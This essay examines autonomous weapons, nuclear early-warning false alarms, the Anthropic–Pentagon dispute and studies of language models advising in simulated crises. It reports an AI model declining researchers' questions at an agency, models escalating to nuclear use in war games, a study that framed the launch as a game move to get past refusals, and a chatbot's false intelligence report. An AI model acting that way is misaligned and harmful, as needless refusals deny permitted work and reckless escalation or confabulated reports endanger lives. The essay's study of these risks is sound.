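In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued that taking a life is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for it. A machine can process information about a target but cannot consider what a human life is worth, so its decision to kill is arbitrary even when it hits the right person. Asaro compared this to a trial, where a verdict is just partly because people have deliberated over it.

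Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, took a similar view in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He granted that autonomous weapons might save lives overall and asked whether letting them decide whom to kill might still be inherently wrong. In later work he argued that people targeted by such weapons are treated as objects and have nobody to appeal to.

One objection is that soldiers already kill people in war without much regard for their dignity. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not think about each person under the shells. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made this kind of comparison in 2016. Asaro could answer that somebody at least deliberated about the bombardment. But somebody also deliberates about launching an autonomous weapon, so he has to explain why choosing an area and a time is enough for artillery but not for an autonomous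 drone.

A stronger objection is that using a human who shoots less accurately than a machine does nothing for anyone's dignity. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and a machine would kill five, insisting on soldiers means five more civilians die. The people living there might well prefer the machine, and it would be strange to overrule them in the name of their dignity.

The dignity argument applies even if a machine is more accurate than a person, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. But as the machine improves, requiring a person to decide sacrifices more accuracy, so the argument is most persuasive when the difference is small. It also counts against some killings that a person formally approves. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, as officers reportedly did with Lavender's targets, has hardly deliberated. The argument applies only to weapons aimed at people,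 so it gives no reason to ban a gun that shoots down missiles.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), writing about learning machines in general. He held that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. He concluded that nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

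Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that no one can be when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned that it could choose bad targets, the commander could not predict which ones it would choose, and punishing a machine achieves nothing. He concluded that using such a weapon is unethical.

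The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for launching the weapon. A farmer who lets a dangerous dog loose beside a school is to blame if it bites a child, even if the farmer could not predict which one. This argument works well for a weapon that the commander knows to be unpredictable, but less well for one that performs correctly 9,999 times and then destroys a bus, even though the commander made every reasonable check.

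Criminal liability for the bus is also hard to establish. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent them. But most war crimes require intent, and a machine has no intent in the legal sense, so there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some deaths caused by autonomous weapons may be nobody's fault. They compare these weapons to other engineered products, for which regulators set a tolerable rate of failure. They argue that using such a weapon can be fair if it exposes civilians to less risk than soldiers would.

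Sparrow's added premise is the weakest step in his argument. Soldiers already kill civilians in honest accidents for which nobody deserves punishment, and few people conclude that this makes a war unjust. A more accurate machine would cause fewer of these deaths, though it might be harder to find anyone at fault for each one. That difficulty is a good reason to compensate victims without requiring proof of a crime, as Crootof proposes, but a weaker reason to have a person approve each shot, because a person who cannot tell that the machine is wrong does not deserve the blame either.

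Governments can also close the accountability gap on paper by naming someone as responsible. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a memorandum President Trump issued in June 2026 places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That is fair to commanders who understand their weapons and can refuse to use them, but it makes anyone else held accountable a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over.

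### One mistake in every copy

A person's mistake is usually local, while an AI system's can recur wherever the system is used. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that identical weapons may keep making the same mistake until somebody notices. He argued that a person should therefore be in a position to stop them.

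Suppose 1,000 soldiers each make one decision to shoot, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. They will make about ten mistakes on average and almost never more than 30. Now suppose 1,000 identical machines replace them, with a 0.5 per cent chance that some unexpected condition makes them all decide wrongly, and no other errors. The machines average five mistakes per operation, half as many as the soldiers, but about one operation in 200 produces 1,000 mistakes and the rest produce none.

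This argument holds even if a machine is more accurate on average, because rare disasters can still occur when the average is good. The example exaggerates, since soldiers also share bad intelligence and orders, and real machines would receive different sensor data. An army could also reduce the risk by launching fewer machines at a time or by mixing different software. A person approving every shot would help only if they could recognise the condition that caused the machines' errors. Someone who could halt the whole group after the first few bad strikes might help as much.

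### Attacks too fast for approval

A missile flying low over the sea at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, covers the last 25 kilometres to a ship in 29 seconds. If ten arrive together and an officer must approve each interception, taking five seconds each time, the officer will have time to approve only five, and the other five missiles could sink the ship.

Navies have used automatic defensive guns for decades. A person switches the gun on when an attack is likely and can switch it off, so that person is "on the loop". Hardly anyone wants to ban this. But the software in automatic defenses can misidentify its target, as it did when Patriot batteries classified friendly aircraft as missiles.

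The argument from speed is much weaker for attacks that a military plans itself, because it can usually choose when to strike. But the argument may come to be applied to those attacks too. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relays Bloomberg's account of the document, in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

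If each side stops requiring human approval because the other might, commanders will treat more and more of a war as an emergency. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official described current practice, so this can be true even if the doctrine accurately describes a possible future.

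### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group wanted a stricter standard than having a human in the loop. It pointed out that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any useful sense.

Diplomats liked the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because it was vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it with two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. Under the "tracing" condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility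 for its effects.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a rocket launcher that has been firing on a town. The drone can search an area of farmland for two hours, and it attacks anything that matches the launcher. The commander chose the drone because the fields were empty. An hour later, the crew parks the launcher beside a clinic. The drone finds and destroys it, killing several patients.

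The drone was accurate, but it failed the tracking condition because the patients were a reason to hold fire and the drone could not respond to that reason. Adding an operator to approve the shot would not have helped if the operator saw only a close-up of the launcher, because the operator could not have taken the clinic into account either.

Whether the strike met the tracing condition depends on what people knew. If the commander understood that the drone ignored bystanders and launched it anyway, the deaths trace back to that choice. But if only the engineers knew, and they had designed the drone for use at sea and never expected anyone to send it over farmland, then nobody understood what it might do there. In that case the strike fails the condition, even though the commander signed the order.

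Now suppose the drone breaks off its attack whenever it detects people near the target, and the commander knows how often this detection fails. The drone might then meet both conditions even if no one approves the final shot. By this definition, an autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control, and requiring a person to click before a weapon fires may not be enough to provide that control.

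Someone persuaded by Asaro will find that too permissive, because nobody deliberated about the people the drone killed. The definition is also hard to apply. Testers can check whether a drone reacts to a crowd, but they cannot list in advance every reason that might make an attack wrong, such as a gunner's attempt to surrender. The definition's main advantage over a rule about who presses the button is that it directs attention to what the people and the machine could respond to.

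### The American directive

The United States avoids the word "control". The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

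The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions. This rule would help with the drone over the farmland, but only if the commander had set a short time limit. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it.

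Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

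The first version of the directive, from 2012, listed possible causes of weapon failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the list, which begins with "human error" and goes on to failures of human-machine interaction, malfunctions and software coding errors. People also make coding errors, but the list names those separately, so "human error" here seems to mean mainly the operator's.

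Some cases are hard to classify. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids the senior review, if it attacks only targets or a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator or the software has selected them.

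How a military uses a weapon can matter as much as what the weapon can do. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators make the final decision to attack. A change of policy could therefore turn it into an autonomous weapon with little or no new engineering.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. That probably leaves out Maven, because it recommends targets but does not fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as itself a weapon system. This would bring the rules closer to covering the stage at which the error at Minab went unnoticed, though a rule about software would not by itself have corrected the database.

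On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

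Congress may make the main requirement harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary, who can rewrite a directive, could not rewrite the statute, but the phrase would be just as vague. Bill text from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) would also require staff to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons after deployment.

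Written principles also need people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the staffing figure covers the whole department.

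Allies use similar phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and has also described its position as "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility". None of these phrases specifies whether a particular drone may attack without human approval.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule.

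The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

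| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| International Committee of the Red Cross | A binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest |
| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | A ban on weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, with limits on the rest |
| About 100 states | Binding rules within a fairly short time |
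| United States, Russia and Israel | Opposed to that plan |
| China | In a 2022 paper, a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, defined narrowly |

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the sponsors of a proposal to start formal negotiations. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia raised procedural objections.

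China's position on autonomous weapons is less restrictive than it first appears. Its 2022 paper described unacceptable weapons as ones that nobody can stop once started, that kill indiscriminately and that can develop beyond their makers' expectations, among other features. A ban that covered only weapons with all these features would prohibit weapons few armies would want and leave most autonomous weapons legal.

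The Red Cross's proposal follows the arguments for human control more closely. Its ban on targeting people addresses Asaro's and Heyns's objections. Its ban on unpredictable weapons makes it more likely that a commander can foresee the results of a launch and answer for them. Missile defences would remain legal within limits. The proposal is weakest in its distinction between people and objects, because a weapon that targets tanks will kill their crews.

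In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations, but the vote does not bind the conference in Geneva. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the convention. States negotiated the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs this way after giving up on consensus. Both treaties are strict, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined either. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set a clear rule that the states most able to build them ignore, though it might still make the weapons harder to sell or defend in public.

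Even without a treaty on autonomous weapons, the law already prohibits using one where it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. A treaty would mainly establish in advance which weapons are unacceptable, so that nobody would have to prove after each strike what a commander should have known.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon used its Claude models. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred using the models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down when the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the technology for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

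The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He did not argue that such weapons were wrong in principle, so his objection would not apply to a sufficiently reliable system. The report adds that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon, so this part of the dispute was about future uses.

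Part of the Pentagon's case is that the decision should rest with an elected government that courts and Congress can check. Anthropic is unelected, and a supplier that can veto a lawful operation has power over national defence without answering to the public. The Pentagon also feared that a model might refuse to work during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind this fear. At one agency, Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms.

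These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but the government went further. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The company challenged the designation in two courts, which reached different results under different laws.

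On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled largely for Anthropic. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a separate supply chain law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought this law also required a hostile motive.

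The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

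Neither court had to decide whether a machine should be allowed to kill without a person's approval. Even if Anthropic wins, military contracts might not keep a limit on autonomous weapons. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system they depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. A supplier that insists on human approval can therefore lose its contract to a competitor without that condition.

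## Nuclear warnings and decisions that could start a war

A leader who hears that nuclear missiles are in flight has much less time to wait for better information than people planning an attack usually have. A missile from a Russian silo would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps ten or fifteen minutes. Confirming the launch and reaching the president take up part of that time. A nuclear launch is the extreme case of a strategic decision, one that could start or widen a war between states, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

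Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. In the three best-known cases, people worked out that the system was wrong, though not always quickly.

### A training tape and a cheap chip

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on preliminary alert. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, although the president was not aboard.

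Officers then checked the satellite data, contacted the radar stations and found that no sensor had detected anything. They ended the alert after about six minutes. The strike on the screens came from training data that had got into the live warning computer.

NORAD had been running tests on the equipment it used to warn the president, which was a latent condition. Describing the incident only as somebody loading the wrong tape leaves this out and makes it sound like a simple slip. NORAD later built a separate test centre.

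Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic exercise imitates everything the sensors would show in one. Whether it would have done so depends on where the false data enter the system. In 1979 the officers found that the data were false by comparing them with the sensors' own readings, and a machine with its own connection to the sensors could have made the same comparison. Neither a machine nor a person could have made it from the combined picture alone.

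The next alarm, on 3 June 1980, lasted longer. Shortly before half past two in the morning, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. NORAD, the supposed source of the warning, had no sign of a launch. SAC's display cleared and the crews shut down their engines. The display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and a display at the Pentagon began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles.

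By this point officers at every command post thought the data were false. The duty officer at the Pentagon still called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was running the same computers to try to reproduce it, and SAC again had its crews start their engines.

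Engineers blamed a chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the line was working. The chip put 2s in place of some of the zeros. This explains most of the readings, but not the 9,000 missiles that one display had briefly shown a few days earlier. The chip's failure was technical, but people had chosen to test the line with a message in the same format as an attack warning. NORAD changed the format afterwards.

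During one of these two American alarms (accounts differ on which), an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that more than 200 missiles were on their way. In a second call, Brzezinski heard that the number was about 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm.

### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

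On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The system showed an American missile launch and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Within minutes it showed four more.

Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, and he could not launch missiles himself. He told them it was a false alarm before he could be sure, and later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. Staff watching the satellite images could not see a rocket, but ground radars would not detect a missile until it came over the horizon several minutes later. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and flawed. He also thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, since five would provoke retaliation without doing much to prevent it.

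The radars detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not keeping up the log during the alarm. He later said that if they had rewarded him, they would have had to punish the people who built the system.

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that Petrov alone prevented a war. His superiors would still have had to believe in an attack by five missiles and act before the radars could show that there was none, although a report that the attack was real would have given them a reason to hurry.

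### What an alarm is worth

Petrov had good reason for doubt even before he considered the number of missiles. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In 100,000 nights there will be about one attack and about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

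(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 per cent. A warning system that catches nearly every attack can still be wrong about 99 times out of 100 when it sounds.

The small number of missiles further lowers the chance that this alarm is real. If 1 in 20 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms show so few, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

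But in a crisis the same alarm is much more likely to be real. If tension raises the chance of an attack that night to 1 in 1,000, an alarm is about as likely to be real as false. September 1983 was a tense month because the Soviet Union had just shot down a Korean airliner, and Petrov could not have known how far to raise his estimate. Engineers can measure how often a system gives false alarms, but nobody has the data to calculate the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night.

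A computer can do this arithmetic as well as an officer can, and a well-designed one would also flag five missiles as suspicious. In either case, the first number in the calculation would be a guess.

### Reasons to leave the decision to people

Nuclear attacks are so rare that a machine would have almost nothing to learn from, and nobody could test it properly. To be 95 per cent confident that a system would wrongly call for a launch on fewer than one night in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 nights without an error, which is more than 800 years. A simulation would include only the faults that somebody had thought of, and the designers of the Soviet satellites had not allowed for the clouds that caused the 1983 false alarm. People have not been tested for 800 years either, so this argument does not show that they are more reliable. It is a reason not to replace a system that has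 avoided disaster with one that nobody can test.

Waiting is also valuable because a mistaken launch cannot be undone. A leader who waits during a real attack may lose some of the country's missiles before they can be fired, but launching on a false alarm starts the war. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea does not have to launch immediately because it can retaliate later. Lin points out that AI could weaken this protection by helping an enemy find the submarines.

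People may also hold back because they are afraid. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of language models in simulated crises, notes that intense fear influenced both Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hesitation gives contrary evidence time to arrive. In November 1983, Soviet forces thought a NATO exercise might be preparation for an attack and readied real nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that an American general, Leonard Perroots, realised what was happening and advised against responding in kind.

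The danger grows if both sides automate. Lin imagines an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the other country also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may interpret their loss as the start of a nuclear attack. If its response is also automatic, the two systems could respond to each other several times before anyone on either side understood how the conflict had begun. Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive prices down by about 9 per cent, and most of the loss was recovered within minutes. A brief automatic pause at one exchange helped stop the fall. Kania suggests similar "circuit breakers" for automated operations such as cyberattacks, but two hostile states have no equivalent of a stock exchange that could impose a pause on both of them.

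### Panic, Perimeter and the missing failures

People can also make a crisis worse. Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which could have led to nuclear war. Brookings argues that an AI system trained on the thinking of the time would probably have recommended air strikes too, but that is also a criticism of the people whose thinking it would have learned from. Brookings concedes that a very good AI system might have advised restraint, perhaps better than some humans.

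Short warning times also limit what human judgement can add. A president who has six minutes to decide, and relies on a summary from officers who had three minutes, has little chance to deliberate. Software that ruled out a false alarm in seconds would give the president more time. This is a good reason to automate some of the checking, but it does not justify automating the launch.

The argument for automating more of the launch decision comes from deterrence. An enemy who could kill a country's leaders and cut their links to the missile forces might hope to escape retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to remove that hope, and it entered service in the 1980s. By most accounts, the leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers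 in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Some accounts describe a "Dead Hand" that needed no officers, and historians still disagree about how automatic the system was.

Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who feels sure of retaliation can switch the system on and wait instead of firing on an unconfirmed warning. Payne also cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because leaders then have less control over whether to carry them out.

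Officers in the bunker would know little beyond the information Perimeter gave them, so their approval would be a weak check. A fully automatic version would lack even that check, and a sensor fault during a communications failure could then launch the missiles. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who didn't know it existed.

A list of officers who stayed calm during false alarms is a weak answer to the case for automation, because if one of them had believed the alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it. Even a perfect record over ten serious alarms would be compatible with quite unreliable people. If people had a 20 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake each time, all ten alarms would still end well about 11 per cent of the time. If the chance were 10 per cent, all ten would end well about 35 per cent of the time.

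People have a worse record in smaller disasters, which leave witnesses to report them. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that their computer had correctly recorded as climbing. Soviet pilots destroyed a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing all 269 people aboard. The value of waiting before an irreversible step is therefore a stronger argument for human decisions than Petrov's example.

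### Language models in simulated crises

Lin says nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But an officer might ask a language model to summarise a crisis or list options, so it matters what kind of advice models give.

In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, now well out of date, run invented countries that could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All the models escalated at first. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

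Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each game, two models, or two copies of one model, led rival nuclear powers. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random accident replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent was not told that it was an accident.

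In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a full-scale nuclear strike. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

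Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario.

A larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios, 76 of them crises that could escalate. They varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording, and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended a strike less than 2 per cent of the time.

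Part of the difference from Payne's 95 per cent comes from the counting method. Payne counts a game if either side used a nuclear weapon at any point, and games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, just under half of such games would include it. The remaining difference probably comes from the choice of models and the design of the games, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent who was also escalating.

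Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were often inconsistent, which an officer who asked only once would not discover. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or strikes 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the two countries' policies.

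*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that even the language a model reasoned in changed its advice. Nine models each advised a country in the last round of a board-game-like contest against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Four of the models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs under every condition. In a version where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and in none when reasoning in Japanese.

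Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in. Given instructions in English, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the gap is too large to be chance. Touchent presented the launch as a move in a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons.

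These games cannot show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The researchers told the models to win or gave them a short list of options, and a model may treat a fictional war as fiction. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to human experts, so their figures do not show whether people would have done better. The results apply only to the model versions tested.

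The more useful finding for real staff work is that the advice changes easily with the wording of the question. An officer who adds a deadline, or describes the situation as a threat to the country's survival, may get a more aggressive answer without realising that the wording caused it. Adding sentences about a threat to survival and a possible strategic strike made three of Jensen's eight models significantly more likely to recommend nuclear options, and none significantly less likely.

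### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

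The report was wrong about the cargo, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes how the error arose. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

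The error therefore occurred before anyone had to decide about the ship. Everyone who later read the report was formally in the loop, but they were judging how to respond to a nuclear shipment whose existence they took for granted. The standard format probably made this worse because a chatbot's guess looked like an analyst's finding. Petrov knew where his warning came from and why that source might be wrong, whereas officers who received the ship report apparently did not know at first that a chatbot had helped to produce it.

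Shortly before the operation, when the aircraft were already in the air, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered both the mistake and the use of the chatbot. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that CNN's account does not explain exactly how they found the error. It is therefore unclear whether a routine check caught it or someone happened to become suspicious.

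The analyst deserves some of the blame for sending out a finding without verifying it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who also worked on the 2024 study with Rivera, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. But the organisation had also made such a mistake more likely. Different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no common standard for verifying the output. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* cites complaints from some senior intelligence officials that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster.

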